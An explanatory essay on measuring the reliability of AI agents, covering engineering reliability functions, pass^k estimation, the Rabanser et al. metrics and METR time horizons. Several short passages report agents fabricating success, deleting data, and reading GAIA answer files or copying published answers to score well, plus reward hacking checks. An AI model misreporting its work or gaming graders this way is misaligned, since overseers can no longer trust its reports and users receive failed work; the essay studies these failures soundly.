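# Defining reliability for AI agents on long tasks with ambiguous or delayed success

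## Agents, long tasks and late or disputed verdicts

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as running a command or editing a file. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which then chooses again, until it stops or someone stops it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Much of the work people would like to give agents is not well defined, and they need some idea of how reliable an agent is before they hand that work over. But Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, a summary of their research for general readers, complain that the AI industry lacks good tools for measuring reliability and even a good definition of it.

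A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the instruction to the end state. The trajectory is the ordered record of what happened in the run. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which proposes a framework for measuring reliability on long tasks, writes it as τ = (a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, a_T, o_T), where each *a* is an action and each *o* is the observation that came back. A grader turns a run into a verdict, which is either a judgement that the run succeeded or failed, or a score. The grader may be a test suite, another language model or a person. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes the trade-offs between them. Code-based graders are fast and cheap, but they can reject a valid answer that takes an unexpected form. Language models can grade free-form work, but their judgements vary and need calibrating against those of people, who are slow and expensive.

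A grader that relies on an agent's own report can pass a failed run. For example, an agent that books flights may announce that a flight is booked when the database holds no reservation. Anthropic therefore separates the transcript from the outcome, meaning the final state of the environment. But a grader that checks only the final state misses what happened along the way. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) classified 6,967 mistakes in 2,518 trajectories from software engineering, computer use and science. In some runs that counted as solved, the agent had deleted data, corrupted a system or fabricated its success.

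### Reliability in engineering

Long before AI agents existed, engineers defined reliability as the probability that an item performs a required function, under stated conditions, for a stated period. Electropedia's *reliability* (2015), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines it in nearly those terms. Adams, in *Reliability*, a short NASA tutorial, adds that a complete reliability statement must specify the probability, the function, the time and the conditions. Adams's example is an aircraft navigation unit with a 0.9991 probability of operating as a named document requires for the next ten hours in flight.

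If *T* is the time at which the item fails, the reliability function is

R(t) = P(T > t),

the probability that the item survives beyond time *t*. It starts at 1, on the usual assumption that the item works at the outset, and it never rises. NIST's *Reliability or survival function*, from the US standards agency's statistics handbook, also gives the rule for building up from parts. If a system needs several independent components to work, their reliability functions multiply, so two components at 0.95 each make a system at about 0.90.

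An average lifetime can mislead because it doesn't show the whole reliability curve. Adams imagines two manufacturers whose products both last 100 hours on average. Product A's failure times follow an exponential distribution, so its probability of lasting ten hours is R(10) = e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.905. Product B's follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 40 hours, which gives R(10) ≈ 0.988. On a ten-hour job, A fails about one time in ten and B about one time in eighty. The curves cross at roughly 121 hours, and A is more reliable for missions somewhat longer than that, so which product is more reliable depends on the length of the job.

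Reliability is sometimes better measured per demand than over clock time. Adams notes that this is natural for a car starter, where each demand is a turn of the key and the engine either starts or doesn't. Most agent tests work the same way. The agent gets an instruction, each run is judged a success or a failure, and reliability is the share of runs that succeed. A stricter measure, written pass^k, is the probability that all of *k* runs succeed.

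All of these methods depend on a known function, stated conditions and a failure that someone can observe. These are usually easy to supply for a navigation unit, but any of them can be unclear or missing for an agent.

Adams leaves the function for the customer to define, and warns that one person's success may be another's failure. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a standard reference on the terminology, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues say that a service fails if it does not comply with its specification, or if the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. A system can therefore pass every written check and still have failed. They also have a category for failures in which some users perceive correct service and others do not. These are usually called Byzantine failures, and the classic case is a faulty component that sends different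 outputs to different users. With agents, two people can disagree even about the same output because they wanted different things.

The conditions are harder to state than they look. Electropedia lists mode of operation, stress levels, environment and maintenance. An agent's conditions include the model version and the harness (the software that runs the loop and supplies the tools), since any test of an agent tests the two together. The phrasing of the request seems to be a condition too, because Rabanser and colleagues found that most models handled server crashes and timeouts well but did substantially worse when the same instruction was reworded. If so, a success rate measured with one wording strictly applies only to that wording.

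NIST can describe a unit as either failing or surviving because, for most hardware, somebody notices when it stops. Avižienis and colleagues also account for failures that occur without warning and for dormant faults, which are defects that have no effect until a particular input activates them. Both are common in agents' work. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* reports that an agent typically makes a first mistake, rarely catches it, and continues with a run that still looks correct.

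The most thorough recent attempt to apply safety engineering to agents broadens the definition of reliability but doesn't remove these difficulties. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) split reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and measured 15 models with twelve metrics. They are surely right that an average success rate hides a lot. An agent that always fails on the same tenth of its tasks is easier to manage than one that fails on a random tenth. But their scores for outcome consistency, robustness and predictability are all calculated from runs marked 1 for success or 0 for failure, so a grader must first settle what counts as success.

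### Length, ambiguity and delay

Length, ambiguity and delay are different properties, and a task can have any one of them without the other two. But writers on agents often use "long-horizon" for any task that is hard to grade or slow to play out. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) treats delayed harm and sparse feedback as challenges of long-horizon autonomy. A Newsroom America news report, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), puts success that is "ill-defined or slow to confirm" into a single class, and its example, choosing a research direction, fits both descriptions.

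A task's length does not depend on how many actions an agent takes in a particular run. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) defines a task's intrinsic horizon, H*, as the smallest number of effective actions with which an optimal policy could complete it. By this definition, a simple sub-task is short even if an agent spends 50 actions failing at it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also notes that repeated failures can stretch twenty operations to eighty, but it does not define long tasks by a step count. It calls a task long when the outcome materially depends on retaining state, maintaining dependencies or recovering from trouble across repeated interactions. In its main example, an agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes, but only two had external effects: renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person. Others measure length by how long the task takes a human,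 as the evaluation nonprofit METR does in its "time horizon" figures.

The dependence definition probably better captures why length matters, but H* is easier to work with. Because H* is the smallest number of actions that completes a task, it is defined only for tasks where someone has already decided what counts as completion.

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) has long tasks whose verdicts are neither disputed nor delayed. In one type, the agent has to solve a campaign of game levels from a command line. That takes many dependent steps, and early errors can spoil later stages, but a deterministic program checks the result. Even tasks that last many hours need not have late verdicts. *EdgeBench* (2026) has 134 tasks that can keep an agent busy for at least twelve hours, and its judge still responds to each submission.

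A task can be ambiguous even when it is short and graded immediately. An Anthropic guide gives an example from an audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The task asks the agent to write a script but doesn't say where to save it, while the tests check for it in one particular place. The agent can fail through no fault of its own, because the instruction fits several goals and the grader accepts only one. The guide also mentions a flight-booking test in which the model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. Its solution was better for the user, but the test counted it as a failure. Anthropic's standard for a good task is that two experts in the field would independently reach the same verdict on it, which is also a decent test for ambiguity.

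Ambiguity is different from having several success criteria, though the two are easy to confuse. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) describes success in open-ended tasks as often both ambiguous and multidimensional, but a task can be either one alone. For example, "Make the page load within a second and keep the file under a megabyte" has two criteria but is unambiguous.

Delay alone is the rarest case in benchmarks because people don't want to wait for scores. Suppose someone asks an agent whether a named bill will become law by the end of next year, and the agent answers in one step. The question has a single reasonable meaning and a public record will settle it, but the answer can't be scored until the bill becomes law or the deadline arrives.

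The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. A clarifying question can remove ambiguity. Only waiting fully resolves delay, but waiting does not remove ambiguity or help an agent that loses track of its own work after six hours. Treating the properties as one also makes evidence hard to interpret. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI found that its models do less well on real tasks from its employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite, and people disagree about how to interpret the gap. This disagreement is unsurprising because the employees' tasks presumably differ from the suite in several ways at once, and a single success rate cannot show which of them caused the gap.

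### The billing system

The following invented case has all three properties. A company tells an agent to make its billing system easier to maintain without disrupting customers, and gives it two weeks. The system works out invoices, applies discounts and charges cards every night. Four engineers maintain it, and a typical change, such as adding a new price plan, takes them 30 hours.

The company gets three verdicts on the agent's work. On day 14, its automated tests pass or fail on the agent's version. On day 20, the four maintainers finish reading the new code and decide whether they would rather work with it than with the old code. Over the following year, the company records how many hours each change to the billing system takes, and then it can compare the average with 30 hours.

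The verdicts can disagree in ordinary cases. Suppose the agent splits one enormous file into forty small modules. The tests pass, but the maintainers vote against the new layout because they knew their way around the old file and are lost in the new one. Then they get used to it, and over the year the average change takes 20 hours, which is low enough to count in the agent's favour.

Suppose instead that the tests pass and the maintainers are delighted, but the agent has altered a discount rule that applies only when annual subscriptions renew, and no test covers it. In January the system charges several hundred customers twice, and the repairs and refunds cancel out the savings from the cleaner code. The altered rule is a dormant fault of the kind Avižienis and colleagues describe. The verdict was favourable when the tests ran and when the maintainers reviewed the work, and became unfavourable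 only when the subscriptions renewed.

Tests can also fail when the work is good. Suppose two tests fail on day 14 because they check for the exact wording of an error message that the agent has improved. The maintainers correct the tests in five minutes and approve the work, which performs well over the year.

The graders in these stories measure different things at different times. None is careless, and each has some claim to measure what the company asked for. The year's costs depend partly on who leaves the team and whether the company expands into a country with awkward tax rules, neither of which the agent controls. It may still be right to treat those costs as the truth and the earlier verdicts as surrogates, which are early measurements that stand in for a later outcome.

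The disagreement affects any reliability figure. Suppose ten companies with similar systems give the agent the same instruction. Nine runs pass the tests, seven pass the review and six bring costs down. The agent's reliability is then 90%, 70% or 60%, depending on the grader. If a run must meet all three criteria, the three totals alone don't determine the agent's reliability. Six runs pass everything if the failures overlap as much as possible, but only two do if the one, three and four failures all fall on different runs.

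The classical definition cannot settle which of these figures to use, because it assumes that the system's function has already been specified. The period *t* is also unclear, since it could be the fourteen days in which the agent works or the year in which the company uses the result. Avižienis and colleagues list maintainability, the ability to undergo modifications and repairs, as a system attribute separate from reliability. The company has asked the agent to make another piece of software maintainable, but this becomes apparent only when someone modifies that software, and by day 14 nobody has. Calling the agent 90% reliable at such work assumes that the tests were the right measure of success.

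## Reliability as success on repeated runs

Even when everyone accepts the grader's pass or fail verdict, a single run is weak evidence of reliability, because the same agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. A language model's output is partly random, and a small difference early in a run can lead to different actions later. It therefore makes sense to run each task several times, and there are two standard ways to summarise the results.

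One is the stricter measure mentioned earlier, pass^k, the probability that all *k* runs succeed. The other is pass@k, the probability that at least one of them does. If each run of a task succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

To score a whole benchmark, evaluators average these values over its tasks. Both equal the ordinary success rate when *k* is 1. As *k* grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls. At p = 0.8, pass@5 is 0.9997 and pass^5 is 0.33. The formula for pass^k is NIST's rule for a system whose components must all work, with runs in place of components.

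Researchers used pass@k first, for code generation, where unit tests can pick the working program out of several attempts. A customer who asks for a refund gets only one attempt. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2025), in *τ-bench*, proposed pass^k for work of this kind. They also gave an unbiased way to estimate it, meaning one that is right on average. If *c* of a task's *n* runs succeed, the estimate is

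C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs in which every run succeeded. With six successes in eight runs, for example, 15 of the 28 possible pairs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.54.

Raising the observed success rate to the power *k*, as *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) does with five runs per task, overestimates pass^k, sometimes badly. For a task with an even chance of success, the true pass^5 is 0.03, but this shortcut applied to five runs gives 0.11 on average. The shortcut also assumes that the runs are independent. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), which tests agents under simulated production faults, warns that they often aren't. For example, an overloaded server could spoil several runs at once. The counting estimate requires at least *k* runs, but it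 doesn't assume independence, only that every group of *k* runs has the same chance of all succeeding.

Yao and colleagues' original result covers models from 2024 or earlier, but people still cite it. Their agents handled customer requests for an online shop (115 tasks) and an airline (50 tasks). A language model played the customer, and the agent had to look up and change database records while following a written policy. GPT-4o, the best model they tested, succeeded on 61% of retail runs and 35% of airline runs. Its pass^8 on the retail tasks was about 25%. *Beyond pass@1* quotes this figure as "pass@8", which must be a mistake, because pass@8 can't be lower than the success rate on a single run.

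GPT-4o's pass^8 of 25% is low, but it would have been only about 2% if the model had had the same 61% chance of solving each retail task. Its chances must therefore have varied a lot between tasks, and it must have solved some of them nearly every time.

### Two agents that score 50%

Two agents can both succeed on half of their runs but differ in consistency. A steady agent always solves the same half of the tasks and always fails the other half, so its pass^5 and pass@5 are both 0.5. An erratic agent has an even chance of solving any task on each run, so its pass^5 is 0.03 and its pass@5 is 0.97.

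If an evaluator runs each task only once, the two agents look the same, with passes on about half the tasks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) models each task as having its own success probability for a given agent and grader, with mean μ and variance τ² across tasks. Accuracy estimates only μ, which is 0.5 for both agents. The steady agent has τ² = 0.25, the largest possible value, and the erratic agent has τ² = 0.

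Real agents fall between the two. *AgentLens* (2026), which evaluates coding agents, ran the model GLM-5.1 five times on 32 test cases. Fifteen cases passed every time, one failed every time and sixteen had mixed results. That makes pass^5 about 0.47 and pass@5 about 0.97. Although half of the cases had mixed results, the overall quality score barely changed between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.94 points around a mean of 67.

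Persistent failure also shows up in recent tests. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analytical tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 had a pass@3 of 0.479 and a pass^3 of 0.292 on one group of 48 tasks, so retrying would have helped with some of them. On another group of 18 tasks, both figures were zero because all three attempts at each task failed.

Which agent is better depends on the job. The erratic agent may be better for writing code against a good test suite, because at least one of five attempts will nearly always pass. The steady agent is better for issuing refunds unattended, if its owner knows which half of the tasks it can do. Long tasks also generally favour the steady agent. Retries can't undo actions such as sending an email, and Milletarì and Kundu point out that they are a burden when each run uses a lot of time and computing.

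The score also depends on *k*. An agent with a 99% chance of success on every task has a pass^8 of 0.92 but a pass^100 of 0.37, and the definition doesn't determine which of these a buyer should care about. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) notes that an average over tasks can also hide changes in individual tasks. If an update makes an agent dependable on five new tasks and undependable on five old ones, pass^k may stay the same, even though the agent is now worse for people who relied on it for the old five. That paper therefore compares each task before and after a change.

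### Twelve metrics

Repeated success is only part of what Rabanser and colleagues mean by reliability. They divide reliability into four dimensions with twelve metrics in total, each scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. In the table, p̂ is the share of a task's runs that succeeded, *c* is the agent's stated confidence, and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

| Dimension | Metric | Score |
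|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | (2p̂ − 1)², averaged over tasks |
| Consistency | Types of action | 1 − average difference (Jensen–Shannon divergence) between two runs' mixes of actions |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 − average edit distance between two runs' action sequences, as a share of the longer one |
| Consistency | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the average of standard deviation ÷ mean for cost, time and so on |
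| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with tool errors ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy with altered data formats and tool interfaces ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Robustness | Prompt | Accuracy with reworded instructions ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between confidence and success rate, within bands of confidence |
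| Predictability | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 − average of (c − y)² |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a rule violation |
| Safety | Harm severity | 1 − average severity, among tasks with a violation |

The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability. For predictability, it uses only the Brier score, which reflects both calibration and discrimination. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, objected that equal weights suit some uses much better than others, and that the score counts the same thing twice if the metrics are correlated.

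Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The benchmarks were GAIA, whose 165 questions require web browsing, reading files and reasoning in several steps, and 26 of τ-bench's airline tasks. Each model attempted each task five times. Where possible, they set the temperature, or the randomness of a model's word choice, to zero. They acknowledge that agents at higher temperatures may be less consistent than these results suggest.

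Outcome consistency was low for all the models. Agents tended to use the same types of action from run to run but in a different order, a pattern the paper calls "what but not when". The order can matter even when the result is the same. If an agent sometimes charges a customer's card before checking the stock and sometimes afterwards, an interruption between the two steps will do harm only when the charge came first. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to solve a task.

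Calibration improved noticeably in newer models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. But an agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence is no help in deciding which results to check. Discrimination, which measures how well confidence separates successes from failures, stagnated or got worse on GAIA. It generally improved on τ-bench, but all the agents were severely overconfident there, and for most of them, keeping only the high-confidence results worked no better than keeping results at random.

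The confidence figures come from asking the agent to rate itself after it finishes. The PREreview reviewer thought this was a weak basis because the wording of the question can sway the answer. Rabanser and colleagues reply that ordinary users of commercial models have no other method. That is slightly overstated, since users can also rerun the task and check whether the answers agree, though doing so would be much more expensive.

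To test sensitivity to wording, the paper used GPT-4o to rewrite each instruction in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. The paper suggests that τ-bench's narrow set of tools limits the effect of a misreading, whereas on GAIA a slightly different reading can lead to an entirely different web search. The test assumes that each rewrite kept the original meaning.

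The near-perfect scores for handling faults deserve more suspicion, because the test may have been very easy. The testing software introduced a fault into 20% of tool calls. But in the published pseudocode, the software itself then retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery on successive tries. A fault survives all three retries about one time in ten, so if the code that was run worked the same way, the agent saw an error on only about 2% of calls.

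As of late November 2026, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which the same team runs, covered the same 15 models and had no results for models released since May. The newest were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All four were clearly more accurate than their predecessors, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable.

### Why safety stays out of the average

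Rabanser and colleagues calculate a safety score but leave it out of overall reliability. They argue that safety depends on whether any severe violation occurs, which an average would hide. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% should not get a high score. They would treat safety as a hard constraint, whatever the agent's other scores.

This is a good argument, but it also counts against their separate safety score, which is

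1 − (probability of a violation) × (average severity of violations).

An agent that commits a violation of the highest severity on 1% of tasks gets a safety score of 0.99. The tracker's second-ranked agent broke a rule on about 6% of tasks, with an average severity just above the value for a "medium" violation, and its safety score is 0.97. Scoring safety separately prevents a good consistency score from making up for a bad safety record, but rare disasters still barely lower the safety score because it is an average.

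*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) uses most of the same measures but does not combine them into one score. Instead, evaluators set minimum acceptable results before the runs begin. This seems closer to what Rabanser and colleagues want from a hard constraint, though someone still has to choose the minimums.

### The change to the consistency formula

The formula for outcome consistency has changed since the paper first appeared, and the reason shows how hard it is to separate consistency from accuracy. The February 2026 preprint gave each task a score of

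1 − s² / (p̂(1 − p̂)),

where s² is the sample variance of the task's *K* results. The idea was to divide the observed variation by the most variation possible at that success rate, and so remove the effect of accuracy. But the variance of pass/fail results depends only on the success rate and the number of runs. It is always K/(K − 1) times p̂(1 − p̂), so p̂ cancels out. With five runs, every task with mixed results scored 1 − 5/4 = −0.25, which the software rounded up to zero. A task with four successes out of five got the same score as a task with two. In effect, the metric was the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed.

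Four readers independently noticed the problem, and the final version, published in June, uses (2p̂ − 1)². A task now scores 1 if all its runs agree, 0.36 if they split four to one and 0.04 if they split three to two. Princeton University attributes the error to using the sample variance, which divides by K − 1, instead of the population variance, which divides by *K*. Correcting only that would still have given every task with mixed results a score of zero, because the ratio would equal exactly 1. The new formula also changes the denominator to 1/4, the largest variance a pass/fail task can have, which makes the score depend on accuracy again.

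Averaged over tasks, the true value of the new metric is

(2μ − 1)² + 4τ²,

in Milletarì and Kundu's notation. The steady agent scores 1 and the erratic agent scores 0, as they should. But an agent that fails every run of every task also scores 1. This is deliberate, because the authors count consistent failure as consistency, and it is certainly easy to plan around. Still, an agent can earn a high score either by being steady or just by having a success rate far from 50%. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time on every task, with no pattern to its successes, scores 0.64.

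The tracker's results fit this. The least accurate agent, at 16.7%, scores 0.80 for outcome consistency. An agent with 50.3% accuracy has the lowest consistency score, 0.55, and one with 79% accuracy has the highest, 0.87.

The score is also too high on average when it comes from a small number of runs. If a task's true success probability is *p*, the expected excess is 4p(1 − p)/K. The erratic agent should score 0, but with five runs per task it scores 0.2 on average. Princeton's defence is that the metric describes only the runs that took place. That is a legitimate choice, but someone deciding whether to use an agent cares about its future runs, and scores from five runs are not comparable with scores from twenty. If the runs are independent, multiplying the score by *K*, subtracting 1 and dividing by K − 1 corrects the excess. This would lower the tracker's 0.55 to 0.44 but its 0.87 only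 to 0.84, so the published figures understate the differences between agents.

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* instead reports how much of the variation in scores is between tasks and how much is between runs of the same task. For pass/fail results, the share between tasks is τ²/(μ(1 − μ)). This share is 1 for the steady agent and 0 for the erratic one, and a success rate far from 50% does not by itself raise it. It is undefined for an agent that always fails, which seems right because there is no variation to explain. But it depends heavily on the choice of tasks. If all the tasks are equally hard for an agent, the agent scores 0 even if it succeeds on 99% of its runs.

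### Reliability and capability

Rabanser and colleagues say that their dimensions are independent of raw capability. They accept that an agent capable enough never to fail would also be reliable, but current agents are far from that, and developers keep producing harder benchmarks. They argue that two agents with the same imperfect success rate can differ in ways that matter to users, as the steady and erratic agents do.

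The tracker supports this argument because agents with similar accuracy differ on other measures. Two of its agents have an accuracy of about 28%, but one scores 0.59 for predictability and the other 0.46. Two others have an accuracy of about 50%, but their outcome consistency scores are 0.67 and 0.55.

However, the same figures are evidence against the much stronger claim that reliability is independent of accuracy. Across the 15 agents, the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is about 0.92. Some of this correlation comes from how the scores are calculated. An agent that always reports 100% confidence has a Brier score equal to its accuracy, so an overconfident agent can raise its predictability just by succeeding more often. Predictability accounts for about three quarters of the gap in overall reliability between the top and bottom agents on the tracker.

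The finding that reliability lags behind accuracy also depends partly on how the two are scaled. Accuracy on the tracker ranges from 17% to 80%. Robustness, which makes up a third of the reliability score, ranges only from 0.84 to 0.99, so it has little room to improve. A slow rise in the overall reliability score is therefore weak evidence that agents are becoming dependable slowly. The findings on individual metrics, such as the finding that discrimination has stagnated on GAIA, are more convincing.

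*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) found nearly the opposite in a study of agents that diagnose root causes of faults. It ran two models, the weaker Luna and the stronger Sol, three times on each case. Moving from Luna to Sol raised the share of cases solved at least once by only 2 to 7 points. The share solved in some runs but not all fell from 32–36% to 7–8%, so the share solved every time rose by more than 25 points. The paper concludes that a stronger model "mainly buys reliability".

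Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* measures aptitude by success in at least one run, and by that standard Luna and Sol are nearly equal in capability but differ greatly in reliability. Rabanser and colleagues usually equate capability with average accuracy, which already includes much of the improvement in consistency, though their tracker describes pass@k as capability and pass^k as reliability. Capability and reliability are distinct under all of these definitions, but whether one improves with the other seems to depend on the task and the metric. The results so far don't justify a general rule that better models are only slightly more reliable.

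### The verdict behind the metrics

Only two of the twelve scores, the trajectory scores, can be computed without judging whether a run went well. Resource consistency covers only successful runs, and the safety scores need a label for each violation. GPT-4o produces these labels by checking the record of a run against a list of rules. The PREreview reviewer noted that nobody has properly established how reliable GPT-4o is as a judge, and Rabanser and colleagues list their reliance on it as a limitation.

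Grading errors affect the metrics differently depending on whether they are random or repeated. If an agent does everything right but the grader wrongly fails 2% of its runs at random, its pass^8 will be 0.85. If instead the answer key for one task is wrong, the agent will fail that task every time. It will then score perfectly on outcome consistency for the task but poorly on calibration, because it was confident in answers that were marked wrong. Such errors do occur, and *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of τ-bench, reports that the original still contains invalid tasks after several corrections.

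Graders can also pass runs that should fail. GAIA's grader compares the agent's answer with a stored one. While auditing their software, the Princeton team found that agents could open the file containing the correct answer, and that many had gone directly to websites that publish GAIA's answers. The team has since blocked access to both. An agent that copies answers can score very well for accuracy and consistency without being able to do the tasks.

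To make their verdicts trustworthy, Yao and colleagues rewrote each customer's instructions until they were sure that only one final database state was possible, and they ran every retail task more than 40 times to find the ones that needed checking. But they concede that matching the database may not be enough for success, since an agent could process a return without asking the customer to confirm it. Milletarì and Kundu define a task's success probability only for a particular agent and grader, so the agent that rewrote the billing system could have a different pass^k for each of its three verdicts.

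## How success falls as tasks get longer

Measures such as pass^k describe an agent's performance on a fixed set of tasks. Someone handing over a two-day job also needs to know how quickly the agent's chance of success drops as tasks get longer. The best-known measure for this is METR's time horizon, the task length at which an agent's fitted success rate equals a chosen level, usually 50% or 80%. Task length here means how long a human expert takes to do the task.

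### From human times to a horizon

METR starts by timing contractors, who have an average of about five years' experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where METR sets out the method. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent and work as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if two people succeed, one in an hour and the other in four, the length is two hours. When there are no usable times, METR relies on an expert's estimate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis by two statisticians at Berkeley, reports that METR relied on such estimates for 29% of the 228 tasks in the suite it used for most of 2026.

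Next, METR runs the agent on every task, usually six or eight times, and a program marks each run as a pass or a fail. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, which means satisfying the scoring program without doing the task, and rescore them if necessary.

METR then fits a curve to each agent's results:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here *t* is the human time and S(t) is the predicted success rate, which follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of *t*. When *t* = *h*, the predicted success rate is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The steepness of the fall in success depends on *b*. The predicted odds of failure are (t/h)^b, so doubling the length of a task multiplies them by 2^b. The fitted values of *h* and *b* are the ones that best match the observed passes and failures, with less weight given to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones.

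An 80% success rate means that the odds of failure are 1 to 4. Solving (t/h)^b = 1/4 gives

t80 / t50 = 4^(−1/b).

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong thread, quotes METR's original time horizons for GPT-5, released in August 2025, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. The ratio is 25/137, or 0.18, which makes *b* about 0.81. With that value, the curve predicts that GPT-5 succeeds on 98% of one-minute tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks, and that each doubling of length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A user who can tolerate only one failure in ten would have to limit GPT-5 to tasks of about 9 minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks.

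### Horizons from 2025 to late 2026

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best agents' 50% horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. GPT-5's measured horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and one GPT-4 version's fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, although neither model had changed. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR attributes these changes mainly to the choice of tasks and to chance, and less to new software for running the tests.

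By then the best agents were becoming too capable for the suite to measure well. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), written after Cotra joined METR, puts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra does not take the 12 hours literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and often relies on guesses of how long they take people. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, and in May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

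METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November 2026. In it, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present evidence from METR's tests of public models, and they warn in the rest of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that the new suite adds open-ended tasks that need judgement, as well as tasks estimated to take people far longer than any in the original. The latest values come from the news site The Information, which Faisal (2026) cites in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months, a tenfold rise each year.

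### What a two-hour horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. METR would treat a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

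METR bases its task lengths on the time taken by skilled contractors who have never seen the project before, and suggests thinking of them as new hires or freelancers. A typical change to the billing system takes four experienced maintainers 30 hours. A freelancer would need longer, so the change counts as more than 30 hours on METR's scale, and an agent with a 30-hour horizon would have less than a 50% chance of completing it. Even this estimate assumes that the billing work resembles METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear success criteria.

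An agent's chance of success can vary widely between tasks at its horizon, even though the average is about 50%. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had an even chance on each task in the mixed third, pass^5 would be about 0.34 and pass@5 about 0.66, far from the figures for the erratic agent described earlier.

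This is fairly good news for someone who repeats the same kind of task, because a few trial runs will usually show which third it belongs to. It helps less with a one-off job, because the horizon gives only the average over all three groups.

The pattern also holds for models other than GPT-5. Nguyen and Fithian examined sets of repeated runs by the same agent on the same task, across 26 models. If an agent's chance of success depended only on how long the task takes a human, and the runs were independent, about 60% of these sets should have been all passes or all failures. In fact, 83% were. Some tasks are therefore much harder for agents than others of the same length, and repeated runs of one task give less information than the same number of independent runs would.

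### How far the numbers can be trusted

The human times used to measure task length are one source of error. In a March 2026 note on its modelling choices, METR estimated that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of the experts' estimates within a factor of four. These errors inflate the horizons of the strongest agents, because the tasks that appear longest are disproportionately those whose length was overestimated. METR's rough correction would lower these agents' 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

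Correcting for failed human attempts has the opposite effect. METR averages only successful attempts, but a person who failed might well have needed longer, so leaving out failures can make hard tasks look too short. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a reanalysis posted on 29 November, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that including failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

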